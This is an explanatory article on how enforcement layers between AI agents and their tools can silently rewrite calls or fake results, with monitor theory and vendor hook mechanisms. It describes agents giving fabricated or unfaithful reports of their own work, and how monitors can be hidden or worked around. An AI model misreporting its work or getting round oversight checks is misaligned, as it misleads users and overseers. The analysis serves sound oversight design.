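# Silent rewriting of AI agents' actions and the false reports that follow

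## How an agent comes to report something that did not happen

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a database, editing a file, running a command or sending an email. When it finishes a task, it writes the user a short account of what it did. An organisation may put another program between the agent and its tools to check each action against the organisation's rules. This program can block an action, but it can also change the action or the result that comes back without giving the agent any sign of the change. This is called *silent rewriting*, and it can lead an agent to tell its user in good faith that it sent an email that never reached anyone.

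### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. The developer's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the request and sends back a result.

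*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model makes no more tool calls and writes a closing message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

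The growing prompt is the agent's *transcript*, the record of calls and results that the model reads as its own history. The model writes the closing message from this transcript and has no other source for what happened during the task. If the user replies, the next prompt includes the conversation so far, so a mistaken report in the closing message becomes part of the history that later work relies on.

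A tool result is ordinary text. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model asks a weather tool about San Francisco, and the developer's code returns the identifier of the call, the content "15 degrees" and, if something went wrong, an error flag. The identifier links the result to a call but not to a weather service. Whoever controls the code between the model and the tool can put any text in the content field, and the model will write its answer from that text.

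*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for software that polices agents' actions, distinguishes an action's output from its effect. When an agent sends an email, the output is whatever the mail tool returns, perhaps just the word "sent", and the effect is a message in somebody's inbox. An agent learns of an effect only through some output.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the last step of the loop as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

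y = M(q, s, c, z)

where y is the response, M the model, q the user's request, s the standing instructions, c the call as the model wrote it, and z the text that came back. The state of the world does not appear among the inputs. A false z can therefore produce a false y even though the model has made no mistake.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers seldom follow everything a coding agent does, so they often rely on the agent's closing report as the main account of what changed. Another agent that picks up the work later may depend on it too.

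### The layer between the agent and its tools

The program that checks the calls is called an *enforcement layer*. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FORGE, which checks each sensitive action before it takes effect. FORGE treats the agent as a component that might attempt anything, because a model can misread its task or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the same division of work, in which the model proposes a call and the surrounding software decides whether to allow it, deny it or refer it to a person.

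Some rules concern a single call, such as a ban on deleting the production database, and others concern sequences of calls. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email can still leak the file by doing one after the other. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a two-state machine for a policy of this kind, "No Send after FileRead". The machine starts in a state that permits any step, and the first file read moves it into a second state that permits every step except a send.

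Errico's sample rule for agents, which is close to Schneider's, denies an email to an outside address if the session has already touched personal data. FORGE allows narrower rules because it keeps a graph of which earlier events each event may depend on. A policy can then forbid an outside email only if the email traces back to both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. The policy engine *Sapien* (2026) adds each new call to the series so far and permits it only if the result is the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows. Under any of these schemes, the same call can be allowed at first and forbidden later because of something the agent read in between.

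When the next call would complete a forbidden sequence, the layer can halt the agent, suppress the call and let the agent continue, rewrite the call so that something else runs in its place, or ask a human. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) already covered halting, suppressing and inserting actions in the formal theory of monitors. Among agent systems, *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing such rules, has one response that asks the user to inspect and confirm, and another that directly runs an operation the rule-writer chose. Errico's specification includes a MODIFY decision, which applies a function f to the requested action a and runs f(a).

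When the layer suppresses a call, it can return a notice that it blocked the call, with or without a reason. This is *open denial*, and both FORGE and Agentao work this way. When the layer rewrites a call, it can return a note of what ran instead, which is *disclosed rewriting*. In either case, it can also return no notice.

Administrators of office email face the same choice. Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online* lists rules that return a message to its sender with an explanation or forward it to a moderator for approval. It also lists rules that redirect a message to other recipients without notifying the sender, or delete it without notifying anyone. An employee whose message was redirected or deleted in this way may well tell a colleague that it arrived.

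### One email to an auditor

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to prepare the third-quarter sales report and email it to the outside auditor. The agent queries the sales database, builds the report, and calls the email tool with the auditor's address and the report attached. Company policy forbids email to outside addresses once the agent has read customer records, and some rows in the sales database are customer records. An enforcement layer could apply this policy silently in at least three ways.

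In variant (a), the layer replaces the auditor's address with that of an internal compliance mailbox and sends the call on. The mail server accepts the message and returns "sent", and the layer passes that result to the agent unchanged. The agent's transcript now contains its original call, with the auditor's address, followed by a genuine confirmation. The agent then tells the manager, "I've emailed the third-quarter report to the auditor", although the report went to the compliance mailbox. If the confirmation had included the recipient's address, the transcript would have shown the discrepancy, unless the layer had edited the confirmation too.

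In variant (b), the layer drops the call and writes "sent" itself. This is a *faked result*, text that the layer composed and presented as if the tool had produced it. The agent sees exactly what it saw in (a), and the manager gets the same message. But here no copy of the email exists anywhere, so compliance has nothing to review or forward.

In variant (c) the call runs as written and the layer alters its result. This happens earlier, when the agent queries the database. The database returns 350 sales. The layer removes the 40 rows that contain customer records, adjusts the row count to match, and passes on 310. Because the agent has now read no customer records, the policy permits the email, and it reaches the auditor. The agent tells the manager that the auditor has the complete third-quarter report, covering all 310 sales. It is right that the report was sent but wrong that the report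 is complete, and the auditor is working from accounts with 40 sales missing.

### Sincere and fabricated reports

In each variant, the agent tells the manager something false that matches everything the agent saw. This is a *sincere false report*. "Sincere" here means only that the report matches the transcript, regardless of what the model believes or whether it has beliefs at all.

Agents also make false statements that no enforcement layer caused. A *fabricated report* is a false statement that the agent's own tool results contradict or do not support. "I've emailed the third-quarter report to the auditor" would be a fabricated report if the agent had never called the email tool. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a tool returns a garbled account balance and the agent answers with a clear figure, $4,182.30.

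A fabricated report can also follow real work. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine was discarding every database command it received. The agent had made a real edit but had no result showing that it worked.

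Researchers differ on what counts as fabrication. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated only if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer still claims an action or result from a tool. Sethi and colleagues include cases in which the agent gives a garbled value as its answer, even though the tool did return that value. Yang and colleagues prefer the term "unfaithful reporting" for false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results.

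Two comparisons distinguish a sincere false report from a fabricated one. The first is between the report and the transcript. If the calls and results in the transcript don't support a false claim, the agent fabricated it. If they do, the second comparison is between the transcript and the *execution record*, a log kept outside the model of what actually ran and what it returned. If the two disagree on the point at issue, the claim is a sincere false report.

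| Case | Report against transcript | Transcript against execution record | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Recipient changed | Match | Differ: the email went to another address | Sincere false |
| (b) Email dropped, "sent" faked | Match | Differ: no email call ran | Sincere false |
| (c) Database result altered | Match | Differ: 350 rows returned, 310 shown | Sincere false |
| Agent never called the email tool | Differ | Match | Fabricated |

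Comparing results alone would miss variant (a), because the mail server returned exactly what the agent saw. Only the call differs, so the comparison has to include the call too.

The test applies to each claim separately. If an agent received the faked "sent" and told the manager that the email had gone out and that the auditor had confirmed receipt, the first claim would be sincere but false, and the second would be fabricated. An unsupported claim can also be true by luck. In variant (b), an agent that wrote "the email did not go out" would be correct despite contradicting its own transcript.

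All this requires a detailed execution record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a log which notes that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. In their terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct what happened from it. In a log like that, variant (a) would look like an ordinary successful email. It would also look like one in a log kept on the agent's side of the enforcement layer, because that log would record the auditor's address before the layer replaced it. When a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, Nian and colleagues treat compliance as undecidable, a third outcome alongside "comply" and "violate". The second comparison can fail in the same way. *Auditable Agents* also grades records by how well they resist later editing, from no protection to digital signatures.

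The manager, who has only the closing message, can make neither comparison. "I've emailed the third-quarter report to the auditor" reads the same in (a), in (b), in the fabricated case, and when the email arrived. If the agent's software displays the transcript, the manager can open it and catch the fabrication, because the transcript contains no email call. The transcript doesn't help in (a) or (b), because it is wrong in both cases. If the manager asks the agent to check its history again, the agent will find the same "sent". The agent could check the sent-mail folder, but that tool call would pass through the same enforcement layer.

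## Why a blocked action still needs an answer

After an agent makes a tool call, it cannot continue until it receives a result. When an enforcement layer blocks the email to the auditor, it has to return something in place of the mail server's response, and the agent will base its report to the manager on that substitute. Computer scientists studied such layers, which they call *run-time monitors*, long before language models could use tools, but for about ten years their formal models did not include results.

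### Halting, suppressing and inserting

In Schneider's 2000 model, a monitor watches each step of a program, the *target*, and can intervene only by terminating it just before a step that would break the policy. Under "No Send after FileRead", the monitor ends the run if the target tries to send after reading a file. Because the monitor sees only the steps so far, it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Once a run has broken such a policy, no later step can repair it. The ban on outside email after reading customer records is a safety property. "A receipt eventually follows every payment" is not, because a run that lacks the receipt now may still produce it.

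*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats monitors as machines that edit the target's stream of actions. It calls Schneider's monitor a *truncation automaton*, which can only cut the stream short. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the target continue, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an *edit automaton* can do both.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), describe the edit automaton by its transition function,

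δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

where Q is the set of the monitor's states, A is the set of actions, and · stands for no action. Given the current state and the action that the target wants to take, the function supplies a new state and either an action or nothing. If it supplies an action, the monitor performs that action and keeps the target's request waiting. If it supplies nothing, the monitor discards the request. Everything else follows from these two moves. To accept a request, the monitor performs the action itself and then discards the request. To halt the target, it discards every request from then on. To redirect an email, it performs a send to a different address and discards the original.

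Edit automata can enforce some policies that halting cannot, because the monitor can hold back a doubtful series of actions and perform them all once the series turns out to be legal. In the meantime, as Ligatti and colleagues put it, the monitor "feigns" to the target that it is accepting the requests. They note that a monitor cannot feign sending an email, wait for the target to receive a reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out, because nobody replies to an email that was not sent. This limit does not protect the finance manager, because a monitor can feign a bare "sent" without a response from any outside party.

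### What soundness and transparency leave open

Ligatti and colleagues ask two things of a monitor. *Soundness* means that every sequence of actions the monitor lets out obeys the policy. *Transparency* means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any sequence that obeyed the policy already. (In everyday use "transparent" suggests openness about what one is doing. Here it means that nobody should notice the monitor as long as the target behaves.) Write P for the policy, σ for the sequence the target attempts and τ for the sequence the monitor lets out. Then for every σ,

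P(τ), and if P(σ) then σ ≅ τ

The sign ≅ means "equivalent in effect", and what counts as equivalent depends on the system. On some systems, closing a file twice is equivalent to closing it once.

Transparency applies only to valid sequences. If the target attempts something forbidden, the monitor may replace the target's sequence with any legal one. Ligatti and colleagues explain that a monitor that must be sound but need not be transparent can emit one fixed stream of actions, or none, whatever the target does. A transparent monitor has much the same freedom from the forbidden action onwards.

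Bielova and Massacci (2008) discovered this freedom by accident in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*. Ligatti and colleagues had drawn an edit automaton for a small market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. They had also given a general recipe for building an automaton from a policy, but when Bielova and Massacci applied it to the market, they got a different machine. The two machines handled a legal purchase the same way, except for the order of taking and paying, and the policy allows either order. They differed when a customer took one apple, browsed without paying, and then paid for two apples and took two. The hand-drawn machine issues a warning and completes the two-apple sale, while the machine from the recipe issues no warning and completes no sale.

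### A program that waits

An edit automaton handles only actions, not the results they return. Ligatti and Reddy (2010) set out to add results in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*. Their example of what earlier models could not express is a two-line echo program, "x=input(); output(x);". The second line prints the value returned by the first, so it cannot run until the first has finished. Ligatti and Reddy explain that in the edit-automata model, the monitor can always suppress an action and receive the next one, as if the target never waited for a result. Reddy's master's thesis, *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (2009), had already made the basic change by having every action return a result, even if the result is empty.

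A later model shows that a system can behave oddly when a monitor suppresses an action and puts nothing in its place. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) describe a server that accepts and answers requests, and a monitor that suppresses some of those requests. Under their rules, the server still moves into the state it would have reached by accepting the suppressed request, then sends its answer. An outside observer therefore sees an answer to a request that, as far as the observer can tell, never took place.

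An AI agent is much more like the echo program than like a stream of independent actions, because its closing message summarizes the results it received.

### Mandatory results automata

Ligatti and Reddy call their model the *mandatory results automaton*. It consists of four parts, (E, Q, q0, δ). E is the set of events, which combines a set of actions A with a separate set of results R. Q is the set of the monitor's states, q0 is the state it starts in, and

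δ: Q × E → Q × E

is the transition function. Given the current state and an event that has just come in, the function supplies the next state and one event to send out.

The model has four kinds of event, each marked i (in) or o (out) relative to the monitor. The target sends the monitor an action (aᵢ), and the monitor sends an action to the system that will execute it (aₒ). The system returns a result to the monitor (rᵢ), and the monitor sends a result to the target (rₒ). When the model is applied to an AI agent, the agent is the target, the enforcement layer is the monitor, and the tools are the executing system.

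Ligatti's lecture slides on the model list six rules for its operation. Two let the monitor take in an action or a result, and the other four let it respond to either one with an action or a result. When the monitor takes in an action and sends out a result, it answers the target without running anything. It can use this response either to deny the action openly or to fake a result.

Mandatory results automata can do more than truncation automata, because they can change actions and results as well as halt. They can do less than edit automata, which may hold back a long series of actions before deciding. Mandatory results automata can't do this because the target produces no further actions while it waits for an answer. Ligatti and Reddy consider holding back actions this way unrealistic in most systems.

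One of their two examples hides certain files. The target asks for a directory listing with the command "ls", and the monitor removes the hidden entries before passing the listing on:

lsᵢ ; lsₒ ; {foo.txt, .hidden}ᵢ ; {foo.txt}ₒ

The monitor needs two states. While a listing is pending, it filters whatever comes in. Otherwise it forwards every event unchanged. The shortened database result in the auditor example follows the same pattern. In both cases the target receives a list that looks complete.

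The other example asks the user to confirm a shutdown. When the target requests one, the monitor opens a confirmation window instead and waits for that window's result:

shutdownᵢ ; popupConfirmₒ ; OKᵢ ; shutdownₒ

If the user clicks "cancel", the monitor returns "null" to the target and the shutdown doesn't happen. The target may not recognise this as a refusal if "null" can also mean something else on that system. Ligatti's slides also describe a monitor that answers every request for new mail with "null". If an empty mailbox also returns "null", the mail program will show its owner that no mail has arrived.

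Because executions now include results, a policy can govern the results too. The file-hiding policy requires that after a listing L comes in, the next event out is exactly the filtered version of L. A rule-writer can also write transparency into the policy, so Ligatti and Reddy drop it as a separate requirement. They call a monitor sound if every execution it produces satisfies the policy.

### The auditor's email as an automaton

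The monitor for the auditor's email needs two states, "clean" and "exposed", and it moves to "exposed" when the database returns customer records.

| State | Event in | Next state | Event out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Result containing customer records | Exposed | The same result |
| Clean | Anything else | Clean | The same event |
| Exposed | send(auditor) | Exposed | Depends on the chosen response |
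| Exposed | Anything else | Exposed | The same event |

For simplicity, the auditor's address is the only outside address here. Every run begins with the database query, queryᵢ ; queryₒ ; rowsᵢ ; rowsₒ, but the traces below start at the email call. The last row shows an email that breaks no rule, from a run in which the agent read no customer records.

| Response | Trace from the email call onwards | Result the agent receives |
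|---|---|---|
| Open denial | send(auditor)ᵢ ; blockedₒ | "Blocked by policy" |
| Faked success | send(auditor)ᵢ ; sentₒ | "Sent" |
| Silent rewriting of the recipient | send(auditor)ᵢ ; send(compliance)ₒ ; sentᵢ ; sentₒ | "Sent" |
| Disclosed rewriting | send(auditor)ᵢ ; send(compliance)ₒ ; sentᵢ ; redirectedₒ | "Policy: sent to compliance instead" |
| Permitted email | send(auditor)ᵢ ; send(auditor)ₒ ; sentᵢ ; sentₒ | "Sent" |

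Disclosed rewriting needs one more state so that the monitor can track the redirected email and attach the note when the result arrives.

All four responses are sound, because send(auditor)ₒ never occurs after customer records have come in. They are also transparent, because they leave permitted emails unchanged. A rule-writer therefore has no reason under these classical requirements to prefer one response over another, even though two of them lead the agent to make a false report.

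Recent theory for AI agents also leaves the matter open. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) models a gate that can allow a call, block it or substitute another. Ray proves that substitution does not let the gate enforce any additional policies, so a designer needs some other reason to prefer rewriting to blocking. The central theorem treats a block as an action with no external effect, and Ray states that this sets aside whether the agent can see the block and whether it tries again.

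Ray's experiments suggest that these omissions matter. On 389 tasks containing planted attacks, Ray ran the same agent with and without a gate. With one gate, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. For a less restrictive gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate on as proof that a block changes what the agent does next, and asks evaluators of such gates to state whether the agent can see the blocks.

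Some current systems return an explicit answer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop that repeatedly prompts the model for a call that satisfies the policy. If a set number of attempts fail, the loop returns an explicit error call so that later steps have a record of the failure. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent to a verified plan. In its worked example, the model tries to skip a required check, the monitor blocks the call and returns an error listing the available actions, and the model corrects itself. After the plan reaches its final state, however, the system silently drops any further tool call.

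### A truthfulness condition

The classical requirements constrain what the monitor does to the world, and a further requirement can constrain what it returns to the agent. The condition below and the two arguments about it are original derivations from Ligatti and Reddy's definitions, not published results.

The set of results R must have two parts that do not overlap. One holds the results that tools can return, and the other holds *marked results*, such as "blocked by policy", which only the monitor can produce and which the agent can recognise as the monitor's. In practice, the mark has to be somewhere that tool output cannot appear, such as a separate field, because an attacker could put the words "blocked by policy" in a document that a tool returns.

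The *truthfulness condition* then requires that whenever the monitor answers an action a with a result r, one of the following holds:

- the monitor ran a itself after the agent requested it, and r is the unaltered result of that action;
- r is a marked result.

Open denial and disclosed rewriting satisfy the condition because their results carry the mark. Faked success fails because no email call ran. Silently rewriting the recipient also fails. The mail server did return "sent", but that result was for send(compliance), and the agent had asked for send(auditor). The file-hiding monitor fails whenever it removes an entry. The shutdown monitor passes only if the system reserves "null" for refusals.

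The condition concerns where a result came from and does not guarantee that the result is true. A monitor could send the email, recall it a moment later, and pass on the server's genuine "sent". It could also attach its mark to a false statement. A stricter version would also require marked results to be accurate.

An enforcement layer can satisfy both this condition and a safety policy if two assumptions hold. First, as long as the run has obeyed the policy so far, the policy allows a marked denial as the monitor's next output, whatever event has just come in. Second, the monitor can compute whether a finite run obeys the policy. The monitor can then forward each incoming event unchanged if the policy allows that, and otherwise return a marked denial.

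Every output then obeys the policy, because either the monitor checked it or it is a denial. It also meets the truthfulness condition, because this monitor never runs an action that the agent did not request and never edits a result. Under the same rule, if the policy forbids the agent to see certain confidential rows, the agent receives a marked notice that the layer has withheld the result. The construction fits the theorem on sound enforcement in Ligatti's slides, which in essence requires that after each input the monitor can find a legal output from which it can continue.

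Telling the agent about a block does not weaken enforcement by a sound monitor, even though the agent can then look for a way around the block. Soundness covers every sequence of actions the agent could attempt, including those it would attempt if it had full information about the monitor. A rule that holds only while the agent is unaware of it is not sound in this sense, though many rules in use may be of that kind.

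Sometimes a monitor cannot give a marked denial. The file-hiding policy allows only the filtered listing, so a notice that some entries had been withheld would break the policy. Schneider gives another case, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of steps for a resource. A monitor can enforce this rule by halting the target, which stops the count, but notifying the target lets the count continue. He concluded that requiring monitors to notify the target would shrink the set of enforceable policies "with no apparent gain". He was judging which policies a monitor can enforce and did not consider the accuracy of what the target might later tell a person, which the finance manager depends on.

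### The conflict with undetectability

A designer may want to hide enforcement from the agent, for example so that an attacker cannot use the agent to map out the rules. Formally, the agent's view of a run consists of the actions it requested (the aᵢ events) and the results it received (the rₒ events). Enforcement is *undetectable* if every view that can arise when the monitor intervenes can also arise when it does not. Faked success and silent rewriting of the recipient are both undetectable, because in each case the agent's view of the email call is send(auditor)ᵢ ; sentₒ, exactly as for a permitted email.

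If a monitor blocks a requested action and returns an answer, it cannot both be truthful and keep the agent from detecting the intervention. Suppose the agent tries to send the forbidden email and the monitor blocks it. The action has no genuine result, so a truthful answer must be marked as something other than tool output. Marked answers never occur in runs without intervention, so the agent can tell that the monitor intervened. A fainter mark does not help, because a mark that the agent cannot distinguish from tool output does not satisfy the truthfulness condition.

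The proof allows one exception, which is to return no answer, as Schneider's monitor does when it terminates the target. The agent then receives no false information and sees no mark, but it also never finishes its work or writes a report.

A designer who insists on undetectability still has some control over which falsehood the layer returns. Instead of "sent", it could return "mail server unavailable". The agent could not recognise this as enforcement, because mail servers sometimes fail. The result still breaks the truthfulness condition, since no mail server produced it. But the agent would now correctly tell the manager that the email had not gone out, while wrongly reporting that the server was down. The manager might waste an afternoon on retries and calls to technical support, but would not assume that the auditor had the report.

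Neither condition mentions the user. All four kinds of event pass between the agent, the monitor and the tools, so they don't include the agent's closing message to the manager. An agent that receives a properly marked "blocked by policy" message can still leave it out of its report, or write that the email was sent. A layer that hides its intervention from the agent could still notify the manager through another channel.

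## Where agent software can change a call, and who sees the change

Makers of agent software let customers attach small programs, called *hooks*, to fixed points in an agent's work. The software passes the hook a description of the call or result and acts on what the hook returns. An operator, meaning whoever configures the agent for an organisation or a project, can build an enforcement layer out of hooks without changing the agent's code. As in Ligatti and Reddy's model, a hook can change an action on its way to the tools or a result on its way back. Some products also allow a hook to act on the agent's closing message before it reaches the user's screen, a step their model leaves out.

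### Before the call

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a PreToolUse hook after the model writes a tool call and before the tool runs. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the hook can allow the call, deny it, ask the user or postpone it. It can also return new arguments in the `updatedInput` field. To redirect the auditor's email, the hook would have to return the original subject, text and attachment along with the compliance mailbox as the recipient, because `updatedInput` replaces the whole set of arguments.

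According to Google's *Hooks reference*, Gemini CLI, the company's command-line agent, merges the hook's new arguments with the model's, so the hook would need to return only the recipient. GitHub provides a field called `modifiedArgs` for its Copilot agents. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lists one called `updated_input` in its *Hooks* documentation.

The model gets no explanation with the new arguments. In Claude Code, an operator who wants the model to know about the change has to return a separate field, `additionalContext`. Claude Code places the field's text next to the tool result as a reminder, which the model reads but the chat window does not display. Redirecting the email with the note "Policy: sent to compliance instead" is disclosed rewriting.

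An operator can easily put the explanation in the wrong field. A hook can give a reason for its decision. If the hook denies the call, Claude Code shows the reason to the model, but if it allows the call, the reason goes only to a debug log. So if an operator allows the redirected email and gives the reason "redirected to compliance", the model won't see that reason.

Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code's engine can also change a call at the approval step. Anthropic describes a callback that runs when the agent tries to use a tool that the permission rules don't approve automatically. The callback can approve the call with changes. HexDocs' *User Input*, a version of the guide for the programming language Elixir, says Claude then sees the result but "is not told you changed anything". It recommends this option for cleaning up parameters and narrowing access.

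### In place of the call

When a hook blocks a call, the agent normally receives a refusal. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the refusal reads "Tool execution blocked by hook" with the tool's name, and the run continues. CrewAI also runs its after-call hooks on blocked calls, so that monitoring hooks run on every attempt. An after-call hook can return a string that replaces the call's result. If CrewAI applies that replacement to blocked calls too, one hook could block an email and another could replace the refusal with "sent".

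If the agent sends email by running a shell command, a hook can fake a success more simply by replacing that command with `echo sent`, which only prints "sent". The shell really does return "sent", so a log of results alone would not show the change, as in variant (a).

Claude Code has a tool that asks the user multiple-choice questions, and a PreToolUse hook can answer them on the user's behalf through `updatedInput`. Anthropic intends this for operators who collect the answers in their own interface, but the model receives an answer whether or not a person gave it. But a hook cannot skip the approval prompt for outside tools whose makers mark them as needing user interaction, because Claude Code cannot confirm that the hook consulted anyone.

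### After the result

A PostToolUse hook in Claude Code can return `updatedToolOutput`, which replaces the tool's result before the model reads it. An operator could use this to build variant (c) of the auditor example, the shortened database result. It cannot stop an email, because the tool has already run. Anthropic warns that any files the tool wrote and any network requests it sent have already taken effect, and that the hook changes only what Claude sees. Telemetry, the monitoring data that Claude Code can export, captures the original result before the hook runs.

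Anthropic also warns that removing error details can cause Claude "to proceed on a false assumption". Suppose the mail server reports that it accepted the message but rejected the attachment. If a hook shortens this response to "sent", the agent will tell the finance manager that the auditor has the report. The operator may not have intended to hide anything, since shortening long output is a common reason to use these hooks.

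GitHub's *Post-tool use hook* advises developers who build on Copilot to change results only when necessary and to add context instead where they can. Some of its sample hooks leave visible signs of the change. One replaces passwords with "[REDACTED]", and another cuts long results and adds a note giving the original length. But a third keeps an error message and only the first three lines of the stack trace after it, without noting that the rest was deleted.

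A hook in Gemini CLI can make a more thorough substitution. It can hide the real output and replace it with other text, or run a different tool and return that tool's result as the response to the original call. Google suggests this for routing calls between tools. In Cursor, a hook can replace results only for tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking outside tools to agents.

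According to Docker's *Hooks*, Docker Agent changes some calls and results by default. It removes passwords and other secrets from both unless the operator turns this off. It also shortens most tool results that exceed 2,000 lines or 50 KiB and puts a notice in front of the excerpt to show the agent that the output is incomplete.

When an agent in Copilot hands part of its work to a *subagent*, a hook can replace the subagent's response before the parent agent reads it. GitHub suggests using this to remove sensitive details or reformat the response. If the hook also removed the sentence "the email was blocked by policy", the parent could tell the user that everything had been sent. The parent's report would be sincere but false, even though the subagent had reported correctly.

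### At display

Claude Code's MessageDisplay hook changes only what the user sees. It receives the agent's message as it streams to the screen and can return different text to show instead. The model and the transcript keep the original, which also appears in verbose mode, a more detailed view. Anthropic suggests using the hook to strip formatting and to hide access keys or internal server names. If a user asks about a phrase that the hook inserted, the agent will not find it in its transcript.

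A Copilot hook can rewrite the user's prompt in both the model's input and the session history, while the prompt on the user's screen stays the same. Gemini CLI can replace the model's output, and one of its hooks can supply a complete response so that the software skips the model. A false report produced this way is neither sincere nor fabricated, because the agent did not write it.

### Who sees what

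The table assumes that the hook adds no explanation of its own.

| Point | Model | User | Transcript | Logs and telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call: Claude Code, `updatedInput` | Its own call, then the changed call's result | The changed call, if the hook also asks for approval | The model's own call | The changed arguments, if a PostToolUse hook logs them |
| In place of the call: CrewAI, blocked call | "Tool execution blocked by hook" | The agent's report | The call and the refusal | The attempt, if an after-call hook logs it |
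| After the result: Claude Code, `updatedToolOutput` | The changed result | A report based on the changed result | The changed result | The original result |
| After the result: Docker Agent, `tool_response_transform` | The changed result | The changed result | The changed result | The changed result, in Docker Agent's own record |
| At display: Claude Code, MessageDisplay | Its original message | The changed message | The original message | No effect on tool logs |
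| At display: Copilot, `userPromptTransformed` | The changed prompt | The prompt as typed | The changed prompt | No effect on tool logs |

When a hook changes a call, the transcript may keep the call that the model wrote or show the one that ran. Charmbracelet's *hooked_tool.go*, from the coding agent Crush, puts the hook's new arguments into its own copy of the call and runs the tool with that copy. The part of the program that requested the call still holds the model's version, so the transcript can keep the original. Crush flags the rewrite in data attached to the result, but the text that the model reads does not mention it unless the hook supplies a note. For Claude Code, the table relies on the HexDocs wording, which implies that the model's version stays in place.

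CrewAI's hooks instead edit the arguments in place, so any later code that reads those arguments gets the changed version. A transcript built from the edited arguments would show the call that ran as if the model had written it.

An operator who uses hooks to record what was executed also needs to know which arguments each hook receives. After a call, Claude Code gives the hook the arguments it sent to the tool. Google describes the corresponding field in Gemini CLI as "the original arguments", so a log built on that field may miss a change to the call.

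### Approval for a different call

When a hook changes a call that needs the user's approval, it matters whether the change comes before or after the approval. In Claude Code, the permission rules check the hook's new arguments, and if the hook asks for the user's approval, the prompt shows the changed call. Docker Agent has a hook that changes calls before its permission rules and safety checks run, so these apply to the changed call. In both cases, the user approves the call that will run.

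A user of Google's Antigravity CLI, another command-line agent, reported the reverse order in *PreToolHookResult overwrite is broken under toolPermission=request-review*. A hook had replaced the command `git status` with `rtk git status', which runs it through the command rewriter rtk. The software showed only the original command in the approval prompt, and after the user approved it, discarded the replacement. If the software had run the replacement, it would have run a command the user hadn't approved.

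The user worked around this by denying the original command and naming the replacement in the reason for the denial. The model then requested the replacement itself. This takes an extra step and relies on the model to understand the reason, but the approval prompt and the transcript both contain the command that runs.

Claude Code's *auto mode* has a similar problem. In this mode, an automated reviewer on Anthropic's servers judges most calls in place of the user, but it sees each call as Claude wrote it, before any hook changes it. If a hook changes the arguments without also returning a decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call and tell Claude that a hook altered it after the review. Claude can then request the changed version itself, and the server reviews that. The hook runs again and can still block the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code ignores any further rewrite, so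 the call that runs is the one the server reviewed.

This denial also shows the model the hook's change, which an operator who wanted to hide it may not expect. But in the same kinds of session, hooks that run as commands from the settings or a plugin can usually change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial.

Operators cannot rely on Cursor to ask the user to check a rewrite. A PreToolUse hook can return "ask", but according to Cursor's documentation, this response is not currently enforced.

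### Rewrites that never take effect

Agent software can also ignore a rewrite and run the original call, so the operator may believe a policy is working when it is not. A Cursor user reported a case in February 2026 in *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*. Cursor's agent starts subagents with a tool called Task, and the user wrote a hook that added an invented secret code to the subagent's instructions. The hook's log showed the code in the instructions, but the subagent could not provide it when asked, and Cursor had shown no warning. Someone replying for Cursor acknowledged the gap.

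A later report, *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, describes the same failure when the agent writes a file. The user's hook replaced the file's content with a marker, but the file on disk held the original text. Cursor confirmed in a reply that only a changed file path takes effect for this tool, although changed shell commands do work. Cursor also suggested two workarounds. A hook can correct the file after the agent writes it, which briefly leaves the original on disk, or a hook can deny the write and ask the agent to send corrected content.

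If such a hook is meant to keep a password out of a file, the password still ends up in the file, while the hook's log shows a version without it. The agent's report that it wrote the file as requested is then true, but an auditor who treated the hook's log as the execution record would wrongly classify the agent's statement as a sincere false report.

Rewrites can fail in several other documented ways:

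- Copilot runs the original call if a hook takes too long, even a policy hook that an administrator installed, though it does show a warning.
- Claude Code also carries on by default when a hook fails or times out, unless the operator has set the hook to block on failure.
- Claude Code ignores a replacement result for one of its built-in tools if the result does not have the structure that the tool normally returns.
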